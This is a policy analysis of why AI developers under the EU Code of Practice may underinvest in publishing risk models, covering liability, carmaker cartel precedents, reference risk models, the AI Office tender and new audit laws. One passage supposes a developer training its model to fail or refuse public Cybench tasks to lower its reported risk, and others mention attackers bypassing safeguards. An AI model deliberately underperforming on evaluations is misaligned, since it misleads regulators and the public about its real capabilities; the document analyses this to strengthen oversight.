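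Developers also publish some of the inputs that risk models need. Ziosi and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have released anonymised statistics on how people use their AI models, though they find disclosure limited overall. They also say that companies often do too little research on how much AI models directly help people, including in cyber offence. Such evidence would help an outsider estimate the ransomware gang's chance of success.

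Developers do some of this work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Forum described the common elements of developers' frameworks in 2024 but did not score the frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues cite its 2025 publications as specific technical guidance that is easy to update. Guidance of this kind spreads practices that the members already accept. The Forum is less likely to produce a method that would raise every member's costs, or to find that one member's estimates are too low.

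### Liability for risks a developer has documented

A developer that estimates an AI model's ransomware uplift at EUR 102 million a year and then launches the model has created a document that victims could use against it in court. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the legal economist W. Kip Viscusi presented accident cases to almost 500 people eligible for jury service in the United States. Weighing the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save did not protect a company from punitive damages, and companies that had put a higher value on each life could face larger awards. The study used mock jurors rather than real juries, but a company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that keeping a careful risk analysis on file is legally dangerous.

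Signatories cannot avoid this problem by making no estimate, because the Code requires one. They therefore have an incentive to express the estimate vaguely, since "moderate" is safer in court than "EUR 102 million". Samwald and colleagues say that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the Code contains no similar statement about risk estimates. Adding one would be easy and might encourage signatories to give figures more candidly, although it would not bind a national court.

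Developers also run legal risks if they do not know about defects in their products. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software that injures people or damages their property, and will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer generally has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Publishing a better risk assessment method makes more defects discoverable, which narrows this defence for every developer.

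Under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held in 1997 that such knowledge had to be accessible. If courts keep that rule, a company with a secret method would not weaken its competitors' defence, but it would struggle to claim that nobody could have known about a defect described in its own files. A cautious company might therefore prefer not to develop the method.

### Other reasons to improve a method or keep it private

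Trade secrecy mainly discourages publication, because a detailed risk model can reveal what an AI model does well and where its safeguards are weak. The Code of Practice lets signatories remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries they publish, and the AI Office must keep the full reports confidential. The AI Office may therefore learn of a better method from one developer's Model Report but not be free to share it with other developers.

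Stelling and colleagues cite research showing that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. They add that when one company makes a commitment, this is evidence against the claim that the commitment is impractical. But a company that adopted every leading practice found among the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. Companies would probably have copied one another more if reputation were a powerful incentive.

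Staff can push their employers for better methods. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk publicly. The Code supports such pressure. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include independence for staff who assess risk and no retaliation against those who take concerns to the authorities. Researchers also build their careers on publications, so an employer that wants to recruit them has a reason to let them publish some of their work.

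Insurers could reward good risk models with lower premiums, but they have no reason to pay for better estimates of risks they exclude from coverage. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that insurers including W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from policies.

Developers may also fear that if a method can measure a risk precisely, legislators will use it to limit that risk. OpenAI dropped its numerical cyber test and xAI removed its draft thresholds, which would fit this explanation but does not prove it. But a developer that expects strict rules anyway may publish early to influence them.

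Developers' most dependable reason to research risk assessment methods is that they need them for their own decisions. Anthropic found its threshold for automated research hard to apply, and OpenAI had to judge how dangerous Astra might be from preliminary evidence. Better methods would help with both problems, even if developers kept them private. This incentive is strongest for research on what an AI model can do, because most launch decisions still depend on capability thresholds.

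### The American carmakers

Carmakers have been accused of collectively delaying technology at least twice. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over pollution controls. The federal government had encouraged the companies to work together on the problem, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, but the suit accused them of "hindering and delaying" the technology from as early as 1953. According to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970), the alleged conspiracy was to eliminate competition in developing and installing the equipment, and in buying patents on it. The companies had agreed in 1955 to license such patents to one another, an arrangement that spreads inventions but removes much of the reward for making them.

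The parties settled in October 1969 after eight months of negotiation. The settlement barred the companies from sharing confidential information on emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to a summary of *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1981), a later order from the same court. The court relaxed the terms in the *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which permitted lawful joint research but still banned agreements to delay installing emission controls.

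The case shows that the government believed joint research had become a way to slow progress, and that the companies accepted restrictions to end the suit, but it proves less than its reputation suggests. A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, the companies refused to admit liability, and there was no trial. In the private suits that followed, the plaintiffs conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay, according to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*.

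### The German carmakers

The European case is better established, because the companies acknowledged their part in the cartel. In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded on technology for cleaning diesel car exhaust. The technology injects AdBlue, a urea solution, to remove nitrogen oxides. More thorough cleaning uses more AdBlue, so a car needs a larger tank or more frequent refills.

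Between June 2009 and October 2014, the companies agreed in technical meetings on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. Each therefore knew that the others would not compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW EUR 875 million in total. Daimler avoided a fine of about EUR 727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

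This was the Commission's first cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development. The Commission treated the conduct as illegal by its nature, so it did not have to prove an effect. It did not establish how much dirtier the cars were as a result, or whether they met or exceeded emission standards. In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, BMW Group maintains that its tanks were consistently well above the sizes discussed. The Commission dropped a second charge, about particle filters for petrol cars, for lack of evidence.

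The decision still allowed useful cooperation. The Commission told the carmakers that they could standardise the filler neck, discuss the quality of AdBlue and jointly develop dosing software. AI developers could probably draw a similar line by working together on a method but making no agreement about when to adopt it or how little they will do with it.

Under the Code, a developer that publishes a better method can raise the standard it must meet. This gives it an additional reason to hold back compared with carmakers, who did not automatically raise the legal minimum by cleaning exhaust better than the law required. Neither case is evidence that AI developers have colluded, and no such evidence has emerged. An absence of publications would not show collusion either, because both companies in the two-developer game stay quiet without communicating.

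### The Californian rule of 1960

In 1960, California adopted a law similar to the state-of-the-art duty. It would make exhaust controls compulsory on new cars once a state board had approved at least two suitable devices. A carmaker that invented such a device would therefore bring an expensive obligation closer for the whole industry, including itself. In early 1964, the carmakers said they would have controls ready for the 1967 model year.

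In June 1964 the board approved four devices, all from independent suppliers, and this approval made controls compulsory for 1966 models. Within about two months the carmakers announced that they could meet the earlier date with their own systems, which relied largely on engine changes and air injection. Drivers bore some of the burden, and Ate Up With Motor's *Before the Muskie Act*, a history of early emissions law, describes motoring journalists' resentment of devices that reduced engine power.

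This case shows that outsiders can end an industry's delay when a regulator can approve their work and the industry must respond by a set date. The carmakers also had a motive to act because they preferred their own designs to somebody else's. A developer facing a costly outside method might likewise publish a cheaper one that works as well. But the Californian board could check a device by measuring exhaust emissions, and the AI Office has no such test for estimates of rare catastrophes.

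### Whether the Code pushes the other way

A defender of the Code could reply that it encourages developers to improve their methods. Under its recital on innovation, more efficient methods deserve recognition and "consideration for wider adoption". A signatory must justify its choice of method, and it must explain changes to its Framework in a changelog. A company that replaced a demanding method with an easier one would have trouble explaining why.

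The recital promises recognition but attaches no specific benefit to it. In the original game, the credit would have to rise from EUR 3 million to more than EUR 11 million before A would publish alone. Wider adoption also makes publication expensive for A, unless adoption costs B more. The recital's emphasis on efficiency should work better for cheaper methods, which developers already have less reason to hide.

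The duty to justify a method has more force, but mostly after somebody has published an alternative. A signatory that kept its old method would need a reason if a university group had published the better ransomware method, but could truthfully say that it knew of none if the only better method were in a competitor's files. The duty therefore does more to increase the value of outside research than to replace it.

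### What developers leave for outsiders to fund

The premise that developers would not do the research is false for some kinds of work and mostly true for others.

| Research | What developers are likely to do | Case for outside funding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | A great deal, much of it in public | Weak for routine tests, stronger for checking them |
| Analysis of usage and attempted misuse | A fair amount, mostly in private | Depends on access to data more than on money |
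| Baselines without AI | Little, because competitors could use the results | Strong |
| Methods that could reveal larger risks | Some in private, little in public | Strong |
| Criticism of developers' estimates | Internal reviews, seldom published | Strong |

Baselines would have a free-rider problem even without the state-of-the-art duty. Suppose a reliable count of ransomware groups would cost EUR 3 million and save each of ten developers EUR 500,000. The total saving of EUR 5 million would justify the work, but no developer would pay for it alone. The developers could share the cost, or a public funder could pay for the count and publish it.

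Outsiders don't know how much risk modelling developers do in private, so a funder will sometimes pay for a method that a developer already has. This may still be worthwhile, because the AI Office, other developers and critics could use the published version but not the private one. It is more wasteful to pay for a test that a developer was about to publish anyway, and a funder can often find that out by asking.

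## Shared reference risk models and developers' private ones

Developers have little reason to pay for baselines that their competitors could use. If outsiders pay for them, the results could go into a reference risk model that every developer uses. A reference risk model describes one scenario, with agreed steps and default values, and is held or published by a regulator. A developer enters its own evaluation results and gets a risk estimate. It can still build a private risk model with steps and values it chooses.

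A call to share risk models can refer to the structure, the default values or the results. In the ransomware example, the structure is the steps of a break-in and the formula that multiplies groups, attempts, chance of success and loss. The default values are the 200 groups, two attempts, 5% chance of success and EUR 4 million loss, plus the curves that turn a test score into new values. The result is the uplift of EUR 102 million. A developer could publish the result and keep everything else secret, or adopt a shared structure and fill in private values.

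Comparisons between developers depend most on the default values. Suppose a rival's AI model does better on the hacking test, so criminals using it would succeed 8% of the time instead of 7%. In its private risk model, the rival assumes that AI would attract 20 new groups, where the first developer assumed 60, and would raise attempts to 2.2 a year instead of 2.5. The rival's AI model then looks safer, with a reported uplift of EUR 75 million against the first developer's EUR 102 million. If the rival used the first developer's figures for groups and attempts, its uplift would be EUR 128 million, which is EUR 53 million more than it reported.

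### The nine cyber risk models

The nine cyber risk models by Murray and colleagues are the closest thing to a public reference risk model for AI. The models classify attackers on an existing five-level scale.

| Attackers | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Amateurs | Phishing |
| Opportunistic professionals | Data theft with bought passwords; stealing logins to sell to other criminals |
| Crime syndicates | Flooding a service with traffic; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms |
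| Capable state operations | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site; sabotage of a large one |
| Top-priority state operations | Espionage |

These risk models could serve as references because each links the attack steps in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue to scores on Cybench or BountyBench, benchmarks that any developer can run. Murray and colleagues say that publishing the numbers lets experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree".

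Each scenario was run with the best AI of October 2025 and with a hypothetical AI model that solves every task in both benchmarks. Estimated risk was higher with the hypothetical model. The 2025 AI increased estimated risk most for amateur phishing, because the simulated experts thought it already helped criminals research victims and write personalized emails. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause, partly because the simulated experts thought that making more attempts would attract police attention.

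Murray and colleagues also used the paired scenarios to examine whether AI lets attackers move to larger victims. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware. For infrastructure, the number of attackers grew more at large sites, but the number of successful attacks grew more at small ones. Nearly all of these findings rest on the simulated experts' estimates.

Several weaknesses matter more in a shared tool than in a research paper. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower uplift for a harder test task, so a developer using their curve could report less risk from a more capable AI model. AI models also do not solve the tasks in the ranked order of difficulty, so somebody has to decide where on the curve a given set of solved tasks belongs. Because the curve ends at the hardest task, whoever maintains the reference would have to add new tests as AI models improve. The nine scenarios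 are narrow, and their total is not an estimate of all cyber risk.

Murray and colleagues also assume attackers have full use of the AI model's abilities, either because they bypass its safeguards or because they run a modified open version. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets this access. If only 40% of the groups in the ransomware example could get it, and the rest gained nothing, the uplift would fall from EUR 102 million to about EUR 41 million. Each developer would have to supply its own value for this factor, because safeguards differ between AI models.

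Jackson and colleagues suggest that separate teams could build their risk models from common parts, such as a list of attackers' steps or a set of recurring risk factors. They call ATT&CK a good starting point for cyber attacks, but know of no equivalent for weapons, harmful manipulation or loss of control. For those risks, researchers would have to agree on the steps before agreeing on default values.

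### What the AI Office is buying

The AI Office has started to acquire its own risk models. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for help with enforcing the AI Act, through the tender *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*. The tender has six lots worth EUR 9.08 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The forum post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding* gives the budgets of four lots, which leaves about EUR 2.3 million for the other two.

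| Lot | Budget |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | EUR 1.8 million |
| Cyber offence | EUR 2 million |
| Loss of control | EUR 1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | EUR 1.2 million |
| Sociotechnical risks | EUR 2.3 million for both |
| Software and methods for testing AI agents | (included above) |

Risk models are an explicit deliverable in each of the tender's first five lots. The contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, risk scenarios and thresholds. It then develops new evaluation tools that only the Commission can use, fits existing public tests into the same framework, and writes a reference procedure and a reporting template. The contractor also briefs the AI Office regularly and, on request, carries out red-teaming (simulated attacks on an AI model's safeguards) and uplift studies.

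FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the lot on weapons, as it announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, with GovAI and two other organisations as subcontractors. The budget is about EUR 600,000 a year for three years, shared among six organisations. The risk model is only one item on the list, so it will probably receive a small part of the budget. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

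These contracts could equip the AI Office to question a developer's Model Report. The Office could run the developer's test results through its own risk model and ask the developer to explain any large difference from the report. Officials could also compare the developer's tiers with the contractors' thresholds, although the Code would still let the developer set its own tiers.

The Commission has promised to keep the new evaluation tools private, but it is unclear from the notice whether it will publish the risk models. If it keeps them private too, they will help officials but will not save developers work or let outside researchers find mistakes. The reporting template may have more influence than the risk models, because developers will probably organise their own analysis around what the AI Office asks them to fill in. SaferAI's part in the weapons lot makes a numerical approach more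 likely there.

### Regulators' risk models in three other industries

Touzet and colleagues note that the role of risk modelling differs between industries, depending partly on how regulators and companies divide the work. Nuclear, banking and insurance regulators in the United States all have their own risk models, but use them in different ways.

| | Nuclear power | Large banks | Hurricane insurance in Florida |
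|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's risk model | One for each plant | One set for all the banks | One for the state, built by universities |
| Companies' risk models | More detailed plant models | Their own stress tests | Mostly commercial products |
| Access to the regulator's version | Restricted | Partial for years; full publication proposed in 2025 | Methods are public |
| Use of the regulator's version | Checks operators' analysis | Sets part of the required capital | Checks the rates that insurers request |

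The Idaho National Laboratory maintains the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's plant models, called Standardized Plant Analysis Risk models. They use a common format and largely industry-wide failure rates, whereas operators' own models include more detail about each plant. When inspectors find a fault, such as a pump that would not have started, the commission's staff estimate how much it raised the yearly chance of core damage. An increase of less than one in a million counts as minor, and larger increases bring closer supervision. If the operator calculates 0.8 in a million and the regulator 3 in a million, they have to find out which assumption causes the gap. The operator may know of a backup pump that the regulator's model omits, or it may have assumed its staff would react unrealistically fast.

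Every year the Federal Reserve uses its risk models to estimate how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession, and since 2020 these losses have determined part of each bank's required capital. For years it published descriptions of the models and examples of their results, but not enough for a bank to reproduce its own results. Officials feared that with fuller disclosure, banks would copy the Federal Reserve's approach or buy more of the assets whose risk it underestimated. Banks objected that a secret formula set their capital requirements and that the results varied unpredictably from year to year. Several trade groups sued in December 2024. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models in full and to take public comments before making major changes, over the objection of Michael Barr, one of its governors.

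An older case supports some of the officials' fears. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that guaranteed much of the American mortgage market, published a complete stress test in 2001. Both companies passed it until shortly before the government took them over in September 2008. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) attributes the test's failure to a house price shock that was too mild and to the regulator's decision to leave the equations unchanged as the mortgage market changed. Publication alone was therefore not the problem, but a regulator that must go through formal rulemaking to correct a public risk model may leave it alone for too long.

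Florida's arrangement began with Hurricane Andrew in 1992, which bankrupted several insurers. Surviving insurers turned to commercial risk models that simulate thousands of storms, and often requested higher rates as a result. In 1995 the state set up an expert commission to decide which risk models insurers could use to justify their rates. The commission's reviewers may inspect trade secrets that the public cannot see. The state also paid a team led by Florida International University to build a public hurricane model, which officials use to check insurers' requests. State law at one point made the public model the minimum benchmark for the windstorm part of the rates at Citizens, the state-backed insurer.

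The nuclear arrangement fits the AI Office best at present, because a reference used as a check can be useful while it is still rough. The Federal Reserve and Florida can test their estimates against many years of loan losses and insurance claims, but the AI Office has no such record for catastrophes. If it used a reference to set launch limits directly, as the Federal Reserve does with capital, any error in the reference would make the limits wrong too.

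### A floor under private estimates

Banking regulators also use a standard calculation to limit how low a company's own estimate can go. Banks that use their own risk models have tended to understate risk, and the Basel Committee responded in 2017 with the output floor, which countries are phasing in. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets, the total that determines its required capital, with its own risk models and again with standard formulas. The figure that counts is

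max(own total, 72.5% × standard total)

If the standard total is EUR 100 billion and the bank's own total is EUR 80 billion, the bank uses EUR 80 billion. If its own total is EUR 60 billion, it must use EUR 72.5 billion. The bank therefore benefits from a better risk model, but gains nothing by lowering its estimate below the floor. Because the floor applies to the total, a very low estimate for one group of loans can still go unnoticed if the others are high.

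An AI regulator could impose a similar floor. Suppose the ransomware developer reports an uplift of EUR 52 million and the reference estimate is EUR 102 million. A floor of 72.5% of the reference estimate would raise the developer's figure to EUR 74 million, which is still under the limit of EUR 100 million, so the AI model would pass. The floor can change the result only if the reference estimate is above EUR 138 million (100 / 0.725). If it were EUR 162 million, the developer would have to use EUR 117 million and the model would fail.

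The percentage makes sense for banks because regulators have decades of data on defaults. Estimates of AI uplift are far less certain, so nobody could tell whether a developer whose estimate was half the reference was hiding something or was right. A floor could also penalise developers for good safeguards. If a developer had reduced criminals' access to 40%, its uplift would be EUR 41 million, but the floor would raise its figure to EUR 74 million unless the reference included a factor for access. For now, if a developer's estimate were more than 27.5% below the reference, it would be better to ask for an explanation than to overrule the estimate.

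### A shared mistake, and tuning to a known test

The strongest reason to avoid a single reference is that everyone would share its mistakes. Suppose ten developers each estimate the number of ransomware groups with a typical error of 30%. If their errors are independent, the average of the ten estimates has a typical error of about 9% (30% / √10). If all ten use one default value with a typical error of 30%, the error of the average stays at 30%. They could then all launch AI models that look acceptable because of the same error. Other countries could make the same mistake too, because governments hire from the same small group of specialists. For example, SecureBio had already won a contract for biological evaluations from the US government before it joined the EU consortium (SecureBio, 2026).

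The errors in developers' private models are unlikely to be independent, though, because developers read the same police reports, may hire the same experts, and all benefit from a low estimate. Averaging their estimates does not remove an error they all make in the same direction. Mistakes in a public reference model are also easier to find, since any researcher can look for them, and the AI Office can correct them for everyone at once. The case for using several methods applies to reference models too, so the AI Office could keep a second one with a different structure for its most important scenarios.

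Developers could also tune their AI models to a reference they know in advance. If a developer trained its AI model to fail or refuse the 40 public Cybench tasks, the estimated chance of a successful attack might fall from 7% to 6%, and the uplift from EUR 102 million to EUR 76 million. Criminals attacking other software would get as much help as before. Keeping the risk model secret would prevent this, but researchers could no longer check it. Keeping the test tasks secret, as the Commission plans to do with its new evaluation tools, would be enough. The developer would know how a score affects the estimate but could not train for the particular tasks.

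A standard risk model can also leave out what a developer knows. A developer may have seen in its usage records that criminals mostly use its AI model to write emails and rarely to break into networks, but a reference model with the same curve for everyone would not reflect this. The AI Office could ask for two estimates, one with the default values and one with the developer's own, plus a list of the changes that account for the difference. The rival developer's list would have two items, the number of groups and the number of attempts, which together lower its estimate from EUR 128 million to EUR 75 million. Officials could then focus on those two items instead of searching the whole private risk model for weaknesses.

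### Who should see which part

A detailed reference risk model could help an attacker, but the danger differs greatly between risks. Criminals would learn little from the published steps of a ransomware attack because they can already read the ATT&CK catalogue, but the same detail about a biological weapon would be dangerous.

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop favoured tiered disclosure, in which the amount of detail readers receive depends on their legal role and security clearance. They thought the structure of a risk model would often be more useful to share than its values, which are more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. Sharing the structure works well for cyber attacks, but for biological weapons the AI Office might publish only a few broad stages, such as design, production and release, and the range of the final estimate.

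| Reader | Cyber attacks | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Steps, default values, ranges of the results | Broad stages, ranges of the results |
| Developers and approved researchers | Data behind the defaults | Parts relevant to their own tests and safeguards |
| AI Office and cleared specialists | Everything, including secret tests and developers' private values | Everything, including detailed steps |

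The nuclear regulator similarly restricted access to its plant models for security reasons. Restricting access means fewer people can find mistakes, so the AI Office would need to give some outside specialists full access to the weapons risk model. Otherwise only the contractor that built the model and the officials who ordered it could judge it.

A shared structure with private values would protect developers' secrets while making their reports easier to compare. Developers would mostly argue about their own values, such as the 40% access rate. A developer at EUR 102 million could get under a limit of EUR 100 million just by claiming that 2% of criminals cannot get around its safeguards. The AI Office would therefore need to test that claim itself, and the tender lets it order red-teaming to do so.

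Workshop participants also wanted legal protection for anyone who reports a risk scenario before a remedy exists, since a company might otherwise keep quiet. They proposed that a trusted body outside both government and industry hold the shared information. Their example was NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was created because companies hesitated to give data directly to regulators. They were more wary of copying the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which draws on many independent models. Governments have pressed the panel towards conservative conclusions, and AI companies would have strong commercial reasons to press a similar body in the same way.

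### Who should pay

A published reference risk model is a public good. One developer can use it without limiting its use by others, and charging for it is difficult once it is public. It therefore has the same free-rider problem as the baselines it contains.

Some workshop participants thought that AI developers should produce at least the baseline risk models and that outside evaluators should challenge and extend them. This puts the cost on the companies that create the risk, but it also lets them choose the default values that everyone else starts from. A levy would make developers pay without letting them choose those values. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, although Congress sets that budget each year. If ten developers split the tender's EUR 9.08 million equally over three years, each would pay about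 EUR 300,000 a year, which is very little for a company with the most advanced AI models.

For now, EU taxpayers fund, through the Digital Europe Programme, the AI Office's tender for monitoring the safety of general-purpose AI, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. The UK government also paid about GBP 64,000 for an outside review of how its AI Security Institute assesses risk, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Commissioned Review of AISI’s Risk Assessment Methodologies*.

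The tender makes officials more likely to use research on reference risk models, since the AI Office has asked for these models and will work on them with the contractors. It also means a charitable funder who paid for another general risk model of AI and weapons might duplicate work already under way. The money would be better spent on three things that are missing: an up-to-date public reference risk model for cyber, a common list of steps for loss of control and manipulation, and independent critics with enough access to examine what the AI Office's contractors produce. Where no list of steps exists, it should be written first, because contractors who begin without one will each invent their own, and their risk models will then be as hard to compare as the developers' are now.

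## The market for independent risk assessment

The argument from regulatory demand assumes that neither developers nor the contractors they pay would improve risk models anyway. This is harder to judge for contractors, because new laws and promises are creating a market for outside assessment of AI models, and an assessor could win customers with a better method. Whether assessors try to develop one will depend on what their customers are required to buy.

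### What the Code makes signatories buy

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, a signatory must have independent external evaluators test its AI model for systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of running such tests and suitable information security. The signatory must give them adequate time, computing power and access, which may include a version of the AI model with most of its safeguards removed. Unless the evaluators agree, the signatory may not store or analyse their prompts or the AI model's answers.

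Samwald and colleagues define an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. They do not say how much paid work amounts to financial dependence. An evaluator with ten equal customers could afford to lose one, since each provides only 10% of its income, but an evaluator with two would lose half its income. Since only about ten companies have the most advanced AI models, few evaluators will be able to spread their income across many customers.

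A signatory can skip the external tests if its AI model is similarly safe to an earlier one, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. For example, if the ransomware developer estimates an uplift of EUR 90 million and adds 15% for the missing tests, the estimate rises to EUR 103.5 million, which is above the limit of EUR 100 million. But because the developer chooses the percentage and judges whether the evaluators who applied were qualified, a shortage of evaluators is more likely to weaken the testing requirement than to delay launches.

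After release, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model, to that version's written reasoning where it exists, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days. Nobody has to pay the evaluators, so this duty helps universities and charities that already have funding but brings no income to companies that sell tests.

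All of this demand is for evaluations. Risk modelling is a separate duty under Measure 3.3, and developers can do it without outsiders. An evaluator could report that an AI model solves 22 of 40 hacking exercises, and the developer could then convert that score into a risk estimate of EUR 102 million or EUR 52 million on its own. If ten developers each launched two leading AI models a year and commissioned a separate outside evaluation of each model for each of the four specified risks, they would buy 80 evaluations a year. The Code would not require them to buy any risk models.

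### Compliance audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require large AI developers to pay for third-party safety audits. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It covers the same developers as California's SB 53. These include Anthropic and OpenAI, which both supported the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

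The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to be audited every year from January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of the AI models the act covers, so an accounting firm could qualify by hiring specialists. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may require it to read them on site and take no copies.

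The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. Suppose the developer's framework in the ransomware example promises a panel of five experts and a safety margin of 20%. The auditor can confirm that the panel met and that the developer added the margin without assessing whether a 7% success rate was a sensible estimate. A developer that promises less in its framework also has fewer commitments it can fail to meet.

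The audit covers the whole section of the law that contains the framework duty, including its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To check compliance with the ban, an auditor might have to ask whether the developer had grounds for calling a risk low. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a risk model would probably have to be very weak to fail this check.

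Law firms have read the duty more broadly. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes AI audits as substantiating judgements about catastrophic risk and showing that safeguards work. The law itself requires a narrower audit report, covering compliance, deviations, internal controls, conflicts of interest and the audit's method. Cooley also warns that the findings could become evidence in court and advises companies to review the role of legal privilege. A developer that takes this warning seriously will probably ask its auditor to cover only what the law requires.

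A developer that has no audit can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, the first fine would be less than 0.2% of that revenue. Most of the pressure on developers will have to come from concern for their reputations, since they must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

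MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimated that the 2028 date would leave roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. About 15 months remain.

### California, Washington and the developers' promises

California has begun to regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. An early version of SB 53 would have required an annual audit, but legislators removed that provision. CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two other bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026.

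SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme for "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. These organizations must meet requirements for expertise, credible methods and independence. The law takes effect in January, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). AB 1405 requires a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell the kinds of audit it covers. The public will be able to report misconduct by auditors. The first Illinois audits will come about a year before the register has to exist.

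The legislature also loosened AB 1405's limits on auditors taking jobs with companies they audit, a prospect that gives auditors a reason to be lenient. According to the bill summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The summary of the enacted version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, along with a general ban on interests that would impair independence.

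In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft under which a federal centre would license auditors and large developers would have to retain one twice a year. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), these auditors would go beyond checking compliance and assess whether a developer's framework and safeguards were adequate. The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 also provides for an external auditor, but the accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press. Earlier that month, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

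| Source of demand | What the outsider does | Status in October 2026 | Must an outsider build or check the risk model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code, Appendix 3.5 | Tests AI models | Binding on signatories, with two exemptions | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits compliance every year | Law, with audits from 2028 | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Assesses AI systems under state standards | Law, but hiring an assessor is voluntary | No |
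| Federal discussion draft | Audits compliance and adequacy | Not introduced when released in June | Perhaps, as part of adequacy |
| White House accord | Acts as external auditor | Voluntary | Unclear |
| Embedded evaluators | Works inside the developer | Promised by two companies | Unclear |

A proposal that Anthropic published in June comes closest to creating demand for criticism of risk models. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it, an independent evaluator would read a developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review. The review would cover the rigour of the analysis and whether the evaluator agreed with the overall level of risk the developer reported. In the ransomware example, the evaluator would have to say whether it accepted the EUR 102 million figure. If Congress adopted the proposal, contractors would have a market for this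 work, which current rules leave out.

### Who sells what

Most suppliers test AI models. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks, Apollo Research looks for deception and hidden goals, SecureBio covers biological threats, and Irregular covers cyber attacks. SaferAI is one of the few organisations that specialise in risk models. AVERI, a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, works on standards for audits but does not sell audits. The start-up AIUC combines insurance for AI agents with a standard that its customers must meet. Governments also have their own testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

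| What they offer | Examples | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI models | METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular | Irregular had raised $80 million from investors by September 2025, TechCrunch reported |
| Risk models | SaferAI | A share of the EUR 1.8 million EU contract on weapons |
| Standards for audits | AVERI | $7.5 million raised by January 2026, according to Fortune |
| Insurance | AIUC | $15 million raised by July 2025, according to Fortune |

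Irregular alone had raised more than seven times the value of the AI Office's whole tender. The sums are not strictly comparable, because investment is not revenue, but they indicate where investors expect to find customers.

Nobody appears to publish a count of how often developers buy risk modelling from outsiders. The clearest purchases on record are the AI Office's tender and the British government's review of its own institute's methods. Developers may commission such work privately, but none of the rules described above would require them to disclose it.

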